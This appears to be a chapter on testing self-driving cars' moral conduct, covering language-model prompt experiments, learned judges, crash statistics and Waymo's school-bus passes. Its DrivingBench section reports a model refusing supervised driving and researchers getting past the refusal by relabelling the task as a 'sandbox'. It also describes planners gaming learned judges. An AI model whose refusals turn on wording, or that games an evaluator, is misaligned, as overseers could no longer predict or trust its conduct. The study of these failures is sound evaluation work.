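A self-driving car should respond to an oncoming lorry but not to the colour of a jacket. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, responds to changes that matter. They used the scene of the cyclist on the road with the solid line. The model gets a still picture from a simulator, with the speeds and distances, and recommends overtaking or staying behind.

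The researchers first looked for a model and a prompt that consistently agreed with expert opinion. They tried three sizes of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that was already dated when they wrote, and ran each combination of model and prompt 30 times. When the prompt included no reasons, every model stayed behind the cyclist in every run. The researchers then added 13 kinds of reason, including safety, legality, efficiency and comfort, and told the model always to put avoiding physical harm first. With these changes, the largest model overtook in 20 of 30 runs when it answered directly, and in all 30 when told to reason step by step or to compare the two options. The smallest model never overtook in more than 11 of 30 runs.

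So the added text changed the decisions, but it is less clear whether the reasons in it did. The researchers always supplied all 13 reasons together and didn't compare the results with those from a prompt of similar length without reasons. Some of the reasons, such as giving a driver enough warning to take over, don't apply to a car deciding for itself whether to overtake.

The evidence for the expert opinion is also weaker than it sounds. It comes from the interviews with 18 specialists in which Suryana and colleagues collected the 13 kinds of reason. The specialists consistently put safety first, and obeying the law mattered mainly when it didn't conflict with something else. *CARE-Drive* says "a clear majority" of experts recommended overtaking. But the account of the interviews cites only six of the 18 as saying the car should overtake. That is a clear majority of those who volunteered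 a view, but only a third of those interviewed.

The researchers chose the largest model and the prompt that made it compare the options, then tried three versions of the scene. They also varied whether the model could give a long explanation or only a few sentences. The table gives the share of 30 runs in which the model chose to overtake.

| Scene | Explanation of any length | A few sentences only |
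|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 77% | 97% |
| Oncoming car, 8.5 seconds from collision | 93% | 0% |
| Car behind, nothing oncoming | 40% | 3% |

With unlimited explanations, the model overtook more often when a car was coming towards it than when the road was empty. Suryana and colleagues count the 93 per cent as agreement with the experts, but the experts had considered a scene with an empty opposite lane. With short explanations, the model sensibly overtook when the road was empty and waited when a car was coming. But it almost never overtook when a car was behind it, although a queue of traffic is, if anything, a reason to overtake.

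In the main experiment there was always an oncoming car, and the researchers varied five things:

- the time to collision with that car, from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds;
- whether another vehicle was following;
- whether the passenger was in a hurry;
- how long the car had been behind the cyclist (12, 18 or 24 seconds);
- whether the model had to keep its explanation short.

That made 120 combinations and 3,600 runs. They summarised the results in a formula for the probability p of overtaking:

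p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = −1.95 + 3.02T + 1.33B − 0.87U − 0.05F − 4.18L

T is the time to collision, scaled from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest, and F is the time spent following, scaled the same way. B is 1 if there is a vehicle behind, U is 1 if the passenger is in a hurry, and L is 1 if there is a limit on the explanation. Otherwise, each is 0.

With all variables at zero, the formula gives a 12 per cent chance of overtaking. A long time to collision raises this to 74 per cent, and a vehicle behind raises it to 35 per cent. Both changes are in the direction expected of a sensible driver. The time spent behind the cyclist makes no significant difference, although a long wait is unpleasant for both cyclist and passenger. A hurried passenger lowers the chance to 6 per cent, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps the model treated hurry as a reason to avoid risk, which would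 be defensible, but the experiment does not establish this.

Limiting the length of the model's explanation had the largest effect. In a scene with a long time to collision and a vehicle behind, z is 2.40 with no limit, and the model overtakes 92 per cent of the time. When the prompt asks for a few sentences in the same traffic, z falls to −1.78 and the model overtakes 14 per cent of the time. On the empty road, the limit made the model overtake more often, which counts against the argument that a shorter answer leaves it less room to think and so rightly makes it more cautious.

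*CARE-Drive* comes closest of these tests to measuring moral competence, because it checks whether decisions follow the relevant reasons. This model is only partly reason-responsive, because its decisions follow some of those reasons but also depend heavily on how long its explanation is allowed to be. After longer waits behind the cyclist, it sometimes became less likely to overtake as the gap in the oncoming traffic grew, which breaks Libert and colleagues' rule that a decision should not switch back as a danger recedes.

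The model showed the most sensitivity to reasons when it gave unlimited explanations, but these were too slow for driving. They took 17 to 20 seconds to produce, by which time an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away would probably have passed. When the researchers connected the model to a moving car in the CARLA simulator, they therefore used short explanations, which took about five seconds. The car overtook when the road was empty and waited when something was coming. In the main experiment, however, the model with short explanations had almost never overtaken, whatever the gap, showing very little sensitivity to reasons.

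### Scoring a path by whom it suits

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, put the reasons into a formula instead of a prompt. It scores a path T by how well it suits each person affected:

S(T) = B(w) · Σ wᵢSᵢ(T)

Sᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the path serves person i, wᵢ is that person's weight, and B(w) lowers the total when the weights are unequal.

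In one example, a policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, a driver wants to avoid delay, and a cyclist wants plenty of room and no car lingering behind. The car can pass with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. With equal weights, passing with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. An oracle built on these scores would therefore recommend the closest pass, which is hard to accept as a fair balance between the cyclist's interests and everyone else's.

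The way the scores fall explains much of this. Once a path crosses a person's threshold, that person's score shrinks exponentially, at the same rate for each metre of distance as for each second of time. If the car is one metre over the line, the policymaker's score at that moment drops from 1 to 0.82, and the cyclist's drops by the same amount if the car passes one metre closer than she would like. But waiting five seconds beyond the driver's patience cuts his score to 0.37, and the cyclist also loses points for being followed. Nobody has shown that a metre of clearance and a second of delay matter equally. Different rates could easily change which path wins, even with the same weights.

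Suryana and colleagues included B(w) to stop a designer from leaving anyone out. If one person has 60 per cent of the weight and the others have 20 per cent each, B(w) cuts the score by more than half. But it depends only on the weights, so it cuts the scores of all four paths in the same proportion and can't change which path scores highest. It can still alert a tester that someone has nearly been left out, because every score approaches zero as any one person's weight does. If one person has 1 per cent of the weight and the other two share the rest equally, B(w) cuts every score by about 98 per cent.

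The method may be more useful in reverse. When a car chooses the small gap, a tester can calculate which sets of weights would make that path the best one. If they all heavily favour the driver, the tester can ask the manufacturer to justify that priority, even if its engineers never wrote down any weights. Small changes in the weights can switch the preferred path, so a tester may learn little from one manoeuvre, but a few hundred could narrow the range of possible weights considerably. The results would describe the trade-off in the car's behaviour without showing that its software weighs anything. The researchers leave open what the right weights are, so the score can't serve as a test oracle until someone chooses them.

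### Judges trained on human verdicts

Another way to get an oracle is to collect human verdicts on some drives and train a model to judge the rest. The usual alternative is a score built from fixed rules. A common one, the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), multiplies together the results for serious matters such as collisions and red lights, so a car that causes a crash scores zero. It then multiplies the product by a weighted average of the results for lesser matters such as progress, comfort and lane keeping.

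Song, Li and colleagues (2025) noticed in *DriveCritic* that trained human drivers don't get full marks from these rules. The drivers averaged 0.90 on one set of recordings, losing marks mainly for progress and lane keeping. A driver fails the lane-keeping rule by staying more than half a metre from the centre of the lane for over two seconds, which a considerate driver may do to give a cyclist room.

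Song and colleagues collected 5,730 pairs of short paths through real street scenes. In each pair, one path was the one the human driver took and the other was an artificial alternative. They chose scenes in which the rules and good sense might conflict, such as moving out of the lane to get round a stopped vehicle. Their lead author judged which path was better in the 1,166 pairs set aside for testing, and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous.

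They used simpler methods to label the training pairs. When a pair set keeping to the lane against making progress, they assumed that the human's path was better. When the paths differed only in progress, GPT-5 supplied the label. It had matched the author's verdicts on 82 per cent of comparable test pairs. They then trained a fairly small vision-language model, first to imitate reasoning that GPT-5 had written for the correct answers, and then with rewards for picking the preferred path. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the author. The last row is calculated from the published counts.

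| Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|
| EPDMS rules | 41.4% |
| Same vision-language model before training | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 without extra training | 55.2% |
| Image classifier trained on the same pairs | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% |
| Always choosing the human driver's path | 78.2% |

DriveCritic is a large improvement on the rules, though the comparison exaggerates the improvement because the researchers picked scenes that the rules tend to get wrong. The last row is more troubling, because a judge that could recognise human driving and always chose it would have beaten DriveCritic without considering the context. The author preferred the human's path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs. DriveCritic isn't told which path is the human's, but more than half of its training labels rewarded it for picking that one, so it may have partly learned to spot natural-looking driving. That would be of little use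 for comparing two automated cars.

The order of the options also affects DriveCritic's verdicts. When Song and colleagues swapped the two paths, it chose the same path in 81.8 per cent of pairs. That rate and its accuracy in each order imply that it chose the author's preferred path both times in only about 67 per cent of pairs. All these figures measure agreement with one annotator, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether a second would have agreed.

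Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, combine a model with the rules. Their vision-language model looks at the scene and decides which rules are relevant, and ordinary software then calculates the scores:

S = Σ gₘwₘsₘ / Σ gₘwₘ

Here sₘ is the score for rule m, wₘ is its weight, and gₘ is the model's estimate of its relevance, from 0 to 1. Suppose a car moves out of its lane to pass a cyclist safely, and scores 1 for safety, progress and comfort but 0 for lane keeping. If all four rules are fully relevant and have equal weights, the car's overall score is 0.75. If the model gives lane keeping a relevance of 0, the overall score is 1. An inspector can see which rule was left out, which is more informative than a bare preference for one path. But if the model wrongly left out a safety rule, the overall score would not show that a pass was dangerous.

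Sun and colleagues assembled 33,577 two-second samples of human driving, chosen because the drivers had scored badly on some rule. Annotators decided whether the driving was reasonable in its context, and judged 15 per cent of the samples to be failures. For training, a rule counted as irrelevant if the driver had broken it and the annotators still approved. If they disapproved, every rule counted as relevant. Because nobody asked the annotators which rules applied, the labels depend on the overall verdict. A model could learn to predict approval and then adjust which rules it treats as relevant to match.

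On 1,083 test samples, the larger version of DriveJudge had an AUC of 78.9, compared with 57.7 for the EPDMS rules. AUC is the percentage of cases in which a randomly chosen reasonable sample gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, so guessing would give 50. With a pass mark of 0.9, DriveJudge classified 84 per cent of the samples correctly, but approving every sample would have been right for 77 per cent of them, the share that were reasonable. Sun and colleagues also report that DriveJudge beat DriveCritic by 6.5 percentage points on pairs from DriveCritic's own test set, after they had removed further ambiguous cases.

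Both systems measure agreement on everyday manoeuvres, which makes them more relevant to the cyclist case than any set of crash dilemmas. But DriveCritic evaluates paths of about four seconds, and DriveJudge's samples last two. The moral question on the road with the solid line is largely how long the car should wait behind the cyclist, and a two-second sample doesn't show whether the car has already waited five seconds or five minutes.

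### Moral Machine cases for language models

Researchers have also given language models written dilemmas from the Moral Machine and compared the answers with those of its human visitors. The survey measures each preference as the change in a character's chance of survival when one attribute changes, so researchers can combine the gaps between a model's preferences and people's into a single distance. Suppose people's preference for sparing the young is 0.5 and their preference for sparing women is 0.2, while a model's are 0.8 and 0.6. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.4, and the distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. A model with exactly the human averages would have a distance of zero.

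A larger model might well have a smaller distance, but that would be weak evidence of how a car using it would drive. The dilemmas state who is in the road and who will die, so the model doesn't have to detect a pedestrian, estimate a risk or steer. Zero distance would also be a strange goal, because the model would have to copy the visitors' preference for the young, which German law forbids a car to act on. Since small changes in labelling can alter a model's apparent preferences, the distance may also partly depend on how the researchers worded the prompt.

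### Unrepresentative scenes and pedestrians who don't react

The choice of scenes can determine the result of a simulated test. Suppose a car misjudges 1 per cent of ordinary encounters with cyclists and 40 per cent of awkward ones, and that one encounter in a hundred is awkward. The car would misjudge about 1.4 per cent of encounters on the road, but 20.5 per cent in a test with equal numbers of each kind. The harder test is better for finding faults, while a test with the same mix of scenes as the road is better for estimating how often people will suffer from them. DriveCritic and DriveJudge use harder scenes, so their results don't indicate how well either would judge a typical day's driving. *CARE-Drive* covers variations on a single scene.

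Another problem is that the people in a simulation often can't react to the car. Many large tests, including those behind DriveCritic, are open-loop, meaning that testers compare the car's planned path with a recording in which everyone else does what they did on the day. Suppose a pedestrian in the recording waited at the kerb because the human driver kept going. If the automated car slows down to let her cross, she still waits. The car has been courteous, but it loses time in the replay and scores lower on progress. Open-loop tests therefore can't properly assess letting people cross, which is a large part of considerate driving.

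In a closed-loop test, the car's actions affect what happens next, so a simulated pedestrian can step out when the car slows. Song and colleagues describe this as the usual gold standard, though it is expensive and still differs from real traffic. Simulated pedestrians react as their programmers expect people to react. If the programmers assume that people always wait for a clear gap, the test will never include a child who runs out, or a man who starts to cross when he sees the car slow down and then changes his mind. A car could get excellent results by learning habits that only simulated pedestrians have.

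Manufacturers can also tune a car to a test they know. Metamorphic relations are fairly easy to satisfy this way. A car that leaves every cyclist only half a metre still passes the check that a cyclist's jacket makes no difference. Learned judges may be even more vulnerable, because Song and colleagues suggest using them to train driving systems as well as to assess them. If a judge wrongly approves one bad path in ten and its errors are independent, a planner that tries 20 different bad paths has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that the judge approves. Training on the judge's approval amounts to searching for such paths, so the car's score could rise while its driving got worse.

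Testers can make this harder by keeping some scenes secret and by scoring the finished car with a different judge from the one that trained it. They should also have people review a sample of the drives the judge approved, especially those that broke a rule, because an automated score doesn't show which approvals are mistakes.

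## What can driving tests and real traffic show?

Simulated pedestrians behave as their programmers expect, so self-driving cars also need to be tested around real ones. An examiner can choose what to look at during a test drive, but sees only a few miles of driving. A fleet in service provides evidence from millions of miles, though researchers have used it mainly to count crashes.

### What a driving examiner takes for granted

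In *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*, Degroat (2015) reported that Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan argued that self-driving cars should have to pass a licensing test, as people do. They noted that most licensing tests cover a person's eyesight, knowledge of traffic rules and physical control of the car. Sensors, maps and software differ between manufacturers, so some cars will drive better than others, just as some people do.

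That is a good reason to test every model, but not necessarily with the test that people take. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating autonomous vehicles*, point out that when examiners grant a driving licence, they assume that someone who knows the rules and can get round a simple course also has the abilities she will need on any other road. That is much less safe to assume of a car, which might recognise pushchairs but not wheelchairs.

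### The commonsense test

In *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021) say we presume, "rightly or wrongly", that people have the common sense to behave ethically in new situations. They think examiners probably should not give cars the same benefit of the doubt, and propose testing common sense as part of testing the rules of the road.

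They start from crash dilemmas, which they consider of limited use to engineers and lawyers. They would change the premises of these dilemmas substantially but keep the idea that a well-chosen situation can reveal how a driver behaves. The aim is a car whose conduct is safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable, or SPRUCE, as Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless Dilemmas* summarises it. For the cyclist on the road with the solid line, the six criteria might mean this:

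- **Safe:** the car leaves plenty of room and crosses the line only when it can see far enough ahead.
- **Predictable:** it signals, and doesn't drift out and back again.
- **Reasonable:** it doesn't wait ten minutes on an empty road, or overtake to save two seconds.
- **Uniform:** it treats the next cyclist in the same way if the circumstances are the same.
- **Comfortable:** it doesn't brake or swerve hard.
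- **Explainable:** someone can find out afterwards why it waited or passed.

Uniformity in this sense means self-consistency, which is fairly easy to check, but "reasonable" is much harder to apply. The criteria can also conflict. For example, a wider gap is safer for the cyclist but takes the car further into the opposite lane.

De Freitas and colleagues discuss testing only at a high level, so a regulator would have to work out the procedure. One possible version for the cyclist would go like this:

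1. A panel agrees on a range of acceptable conduct, such as waiting for up to a minute and then passing with at least 1.5 metres to spare.
2. The examiner runs the scene on a closed track, with a dummy cyclist and without telling the manufacturer in advance which scene to expect.
3. The examiner runs it again with a change that matters, such as an ambulance behind the car, and then with one that doesn't, such as a different jacket on the dummy.
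4. The manufacturer explains each decision from the car's records.
5. The examiner alters the scene to test the explanation. If the car supposedly waited because a bend hid the road ahead, it should pass once the view is clear.

The first two steps measure agreement, and the third measures reason-responsiveness. The last two would expose an explanation unconnected to the driving. This version would give supporters of both moral competence and the consistency standard some of the evidence they want, but it would be slow, and track time is limited. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes a standard testing "curriculum" meant to use that time efficiently and ensure that certification includes some uncommon scenarios.

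### British and Dutch examiners

Two countries are already adapting their driving examiners' methods to assess self-driving cars. In Britain, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs the driving test, has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency on a set of behavioural competencies for self-driving vehicles. According to the Department for Transport, the agencies applied the framework that examiners use to assess people. Officials will first use the competencies to consider applications for commercial pilot schemes, and the department expects the competencies to help with full authorisation later.

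The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a different approach for automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car within its lane. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the examiner training programme at CBR, the Dutch driving test organisation. Assessors would compare the car's driving with human standards in several categories.

The Dutch definition has the advantage of identifying actual people. To find out how long a careful and competent driver waits behind a cyclist, assessors could put 40 qualified candidates on the road and time them. They would get a range of times, probably a fairly wide one, but it would give the manufacturer a target. A British examiner with a list of behaviours still has to decide what counts as a considerate wait. However, the Dutch proposal currently covers only lane keeping, so it doesn't apply to overtaking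 a cyclist.

Both approaches are more demanding than a basic licence test, but both draw on standards written for people. An examiner knows which mistakes human drivers make and where to look for them. A self-driving car can make other mistakes, such as obeying a stop sign printed on an advertisement, and a framework built for people may not cover them.

### The crash record

Waymo has published more about its crashes than any other robotaxi company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the types of crash that automated and human drivers have, summarises the company's early studies. In these, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with human drivers over 7.1 million driverless miles, then extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles in a second study, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

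In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, published an independent study. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that it covered four cities from 2021 to 2024. The table compares the results. Its figures from Waymo's own studies include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Source of the analysis | Reduction compared with human drivers |
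|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Waymo | 80% in injury crashes, 55% in police-reported crashes |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Waymo | 85% in serious-injury crashes |
| Waymo's website, to June 2026 | 271 million | Waymo | 95% in serious-injury crashes |
| IIHS, 2026 | About 50 million | IIHS, using Waymo's mileage | 81% in injury crashes, 68% in police-reportable crashes |

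The 271 million miles are the total for the five areas Waymo lists. The company says its cars had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes there than average drivers would have had, which implies about three such crashes instead of an expected 58. These figures are newer than the peer-reviewed ones but come from Waymo's own website.

The IIHS result matters most because Waymo didn't carry out the analysis. Companies must report many bumps that ordinary drivers wouldn't report to the police, so the researchers reviewed 736 reports and kept only the crashes that police would probably have recorded, about 22 per cent. Waymo had 64 of these while driving without a human driver, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people. Human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over the same 50 million miles, so chance cannot explain the gap. But the comparison depends on mileage that Waymo volunteered.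 The other companies supplied none, so nobody could calculate a meaningful rate for them.

The average also doesn't show how much the results varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, though IIHS warned that the Austin sample was small.

The roads also differed. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slower streets tend to be milder. Guo, one of the Virginia Tech researchers, calls this a potential selection bias, because companies choose safer settings for their first deployments. He wants self-driving cars and human drivers compared in similar driving scenarios.

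### An attentive driver as the benchmark

Beating the human average is easier than matching a careful and competent driver. By the IIHS figures, attentive drivers would have to crash 68 per cent less often than average to match Waymo. That would be hard to achieve, but the study doesn't show whether they do.

The Department for Transport mentions an operator that compares its system with an "ideal human driver" who never gets distracted or tired. The department says this ideal may resemble the careful and competent driver under some definitions. Waymo has published such a model, called NIEON, which simulates an unimpaired driver who always watches the danger. In 2022 the company reported that, in reconstructions of a small set of fatal crashes in Arizona, the simulated driver avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent.

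This model is a better benchmark than the average driver, but Waymo built it, ran the simulations and supplied the software under test. The model also covers only emergencies, so it can't show how long an ideal driver would wait behind a cyclist.

### The rule of three

Deaths are the outcome that people care about most, but they are too rare to settle much quickly. Suppose a fleet causes deaths at a steady rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is

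P = e^(−rn)

If P is 5 per cent, rn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So if a fleet has driven n miles without a death, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true death rate is below 3/n per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

US roads have had about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). A fleet would need to drive about 273 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.000000011) to show that it was safer than the lower rate, or about 214 million to show that it was safer than the higher one.

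Waymo had driven nearly 273 million miles by June 2026, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a queue of traffic that included an empty Waymo, killing someone. The robotaxi was not to blame, but a count that ignores fault includes the death. After a single death, the fleet needs to drive about 431 million miles to support the same conclusion.

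A fleet twice as safe as the average driver would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22 per cent chance of covering 273 million miles without a death. The rule also assumes a constant death rate, but Waymo has changed its software many times, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

The same arithmetic explains why a driving test depends on the examiner's assumptions. A ten-mile drive without a serious fault shows only that such faults happen fewer than three times every ten miles on average.

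### What crash rates leave out

A car that passes a cyclist with half a metre to spare may frighten her badly, but it won't appear in the crash figures unless it hits her. The same is true of a car that creeps towards a pedestrian to hurry him across. Enough close passes will eventually produce a crash, so the figures do contain some information about discourtesy, but only after someone has been hurt.

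Crash totals can also hide an unfair distribution of risk. Suppose drivers in a town injure 80 people in cars and 20 cyclists a year, and a robotaxi fleet that replaces them injures 20 people in cars and 30 cyclists. Total injuries fall from 100 to 50, but injuries to cyclists rise by half. The British draft principle on disproportionate risk would count against that fleet.

Waymo's results don't show this pattern for the groups it counts. Over the 56.7 million miles, Waymo reports 92 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 82 per cent fewer for cyclists and for motorcyclists. The figures are encouraging, but Waymo counts all pedestrians as one group. If the cars were worse at yielding to wheelchair users, the overall figure for pedestrians could still look excellent.

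For companies that don't publish their mileage, researchers can compare only the mix of crashes, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does. If cyclists made up a larger share of a company's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, that would be a reason to investigate. But the mix doesn't show how often a company's cars crash, because it would stay the same if every kind of crash doubled.

Obstruction is the hardest of these to see. Since 2021, American companies have had to report collisions in which the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* points out that this data rarely includes cars that block junctions or delay emergency vehicles. A robotaxi that holds up a fire engine for three minutes could cause a death without being in a collision. A car that stops whenever it is unsure may improve its own crash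 record while obstructing the traffic behind it.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop sign is out. In September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. The federal regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation the next month. Waymo said that the bus had partly blocked the driveway the robotaxi was leaving, and that its lights and stop sign weren't visible from the car.

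More cases came from Austin, where the school district had counted 19 illegal passes by late November. At least five happened after Waymo updated its software to fix the problem. In December the company issued a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles, which consisted of a software update. The district reported further violations, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation.

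These passes could have had several causes, and each would need a different repair:

- **Perception:** the software didn't detect the lights or the stop sign.
- **Rule-following:** it detected them but applied the wrong rule, perhaps by stopping briefly and then driving on, as at an ordinary stop sign.
- **Judgement:** it lacked some of the usual signals and failed to infer from the bus and the children that it should wait.

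If Waymo's account of Atlanta is right, the failure began because the car couldn't see the bus's lights. But a careful driver who saw children stepping off a yellow bus would have waited even without seeing the lights, so the car's judgement failed too. The repeated passes in Austin look more like failures of perception or rule-following, because the law leaves no room for judgement when the lights are visible. Investigators could test this by checking the car's records to see whether it detected the lights, then running the same scene in a simulator with the lights in plain view.

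In California, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol units that were slowing the traffic behind them. This is closer to a failure of judgement, because a car might detect the patrol vehicles perfectly and find a lawful gap but still fail to infer that it should stay back.

Nobody needs a panel to decide whether a car may pass a stopped school bus, so the cars plainly failed the consistency standard. A supporter of moral competence could add that a car would have needed fewer corrections if it had recognised that the rule protects children who may run into the road. That is plausible for Atlanta but less convincing for Austin, because a car that misses the flashing lights will make the wrong decision however well it reasons.

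### A model that would not drive

A car can also drive differently depending on how someone describes its task. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) connected four general-purpose AI models to a real Toyota Corolla in a parking lot. Each model received camera images and sent back commands for steering, speed and duration. The car continued to follow the last command while the model generated the next one, and a human driver kept a foot over the brake.

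The 127-metre course was marked with cones, and each model had up to three attempts. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, was the only one to finish, on its second attempt. It took nearly five minutes, whereas a person would need less than one. Claude Fable 5.1 got 45 per cent of the way, and the other two failed at the first corner.

During development, Astra often refused to send any commands, although GPT-5.6 Sol drove with the same prompts and tools. Astra sometimes drove when the prompt described the car as real. But when the researchers told it to rely on the software's status reports, and those reports identified a physical vehicle, it consistently refused.

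When the researchers tried to reassure Astra by adding that a licensed driver was ready to brake and that the car had completed more than ten supervised runs, Astra refused even earlier. When they told it to act without deliberating, it drove in none of 16 conversations. Some models started when told that the task was a simulation, but they stopped when the camera images indicated otherwise.

The researchers eventually removed the label identifying a physical vehicle, added "sandbox" to the name of the software connection, and described the task's steps with less detail about the setting. After that, every model drove on every attempt.

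This looks like a failure of self-consistency, because the car, the parking lot and the danger to bystanders had not changed. Unlike the colour of a cyclist's jacket, whether the car is real matters morally, and a model with little or no training in driving has a good reason to refuse to control a real one. But the camera images showed a real parking lot throughout, and Astra's decision depended on how prominently the text mentioned that the car was real. A person who thought it wrong to drive would not change her mind because people had stopped reminding her of this.

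The final runs alone showed no sign of this. Ramabadran and colleagues also mention a separate test in which Astra refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions for a robot arm. The model's caution in one setting therefore poorly predicted its caution in another.

The evidence is limited because the researchers changed the wording and the controls together during development, without controlled comparisons, and gave each model only one independent run in the final trials. Robotaxis don't normally take written instructions of this kind, so the result matters more for driving systems built around language models. Their makers would need to test whether harmless changes to the instructions alter the driving.

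The attempts also showed that a correct explanation can be followed by incorrect driving. After failing twice, Sol correctly wrote that it should ignore the colours of the cones and follow the line they formed, but it then sent two commands to drive straight ahead and left the course at the same place as before.

### Recording conduct in service

After Britain authorises self-driving cars, the Secretary of State must publish a yearly report on the fleet, including how well its performance fits the safety principles. The 2024 Act gives regulators powers to demand data, but the Department for Transport has not yet decided which performance measures to use. Respondents to its call for evidence suggested both lagging measures, such as injuries, and leading measures, which record behaviour that tends to come before harm.

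Most moral conduct in traffic needs leading measures. A car already estimates the positions and speeds of the people around it, so it could record a good deal:

| Situation | What the car could record |
|---|---|
| Passing a cyclist | The gap, the speed and the time spent behind her |
| A pedestrian waiting to cross | Whether the car yielded, and whether the person stepped back or hurried |
| An emergency vehicle approaching | The time until the car was out of its way |
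| Breaking a traffic rule | The rule, the traffic at the time and the logged reason |

The log would need to include every encounter, or a random sample of them, because the rate of bad passes can't be calculated without the number of good ones. This evidence builds up far faster than evidence about deaths. If a regulator wants fewer than one pass in a thousand to be too close, then by the rule of three a fleet would need 3,000 passes without a close one. At 500 encounters a week, the invented figure for cyclists on roads with solid lines, that would take six weeks.

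Regulators could use the same log to test stability. Suppose a fleet makes three close passes in 3,000 before a software update and 12 in the next 3,000. If the update had made no difference, the chance that 12 or more of the 15 close passes would come after it would be only about 2 per cent. The regulator could ask for an explanation before anyone was hurt.

Measurements alone can't show whether a wait was considerate, so people would have to judge some of the encounters. A panel could watch a random sample of clips that stop before the outcome, without knowing whether a human or software was driving, or which version of the software. The regulator could then publish the results separately for each kind of error and each group of road users. Recording which group people belong to raises privacy problems, so the regulator would need to limit what data companies keep and for how long.

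A car's log can also miss the worst failures. If the software fails to detect a cyclist, it may record no encounter at all. Regulators therefore need reports from outside the car too, from fire crews, cyclists and bus drivers. In Austin, cameras on the school buses recorded the robotaxis going past.
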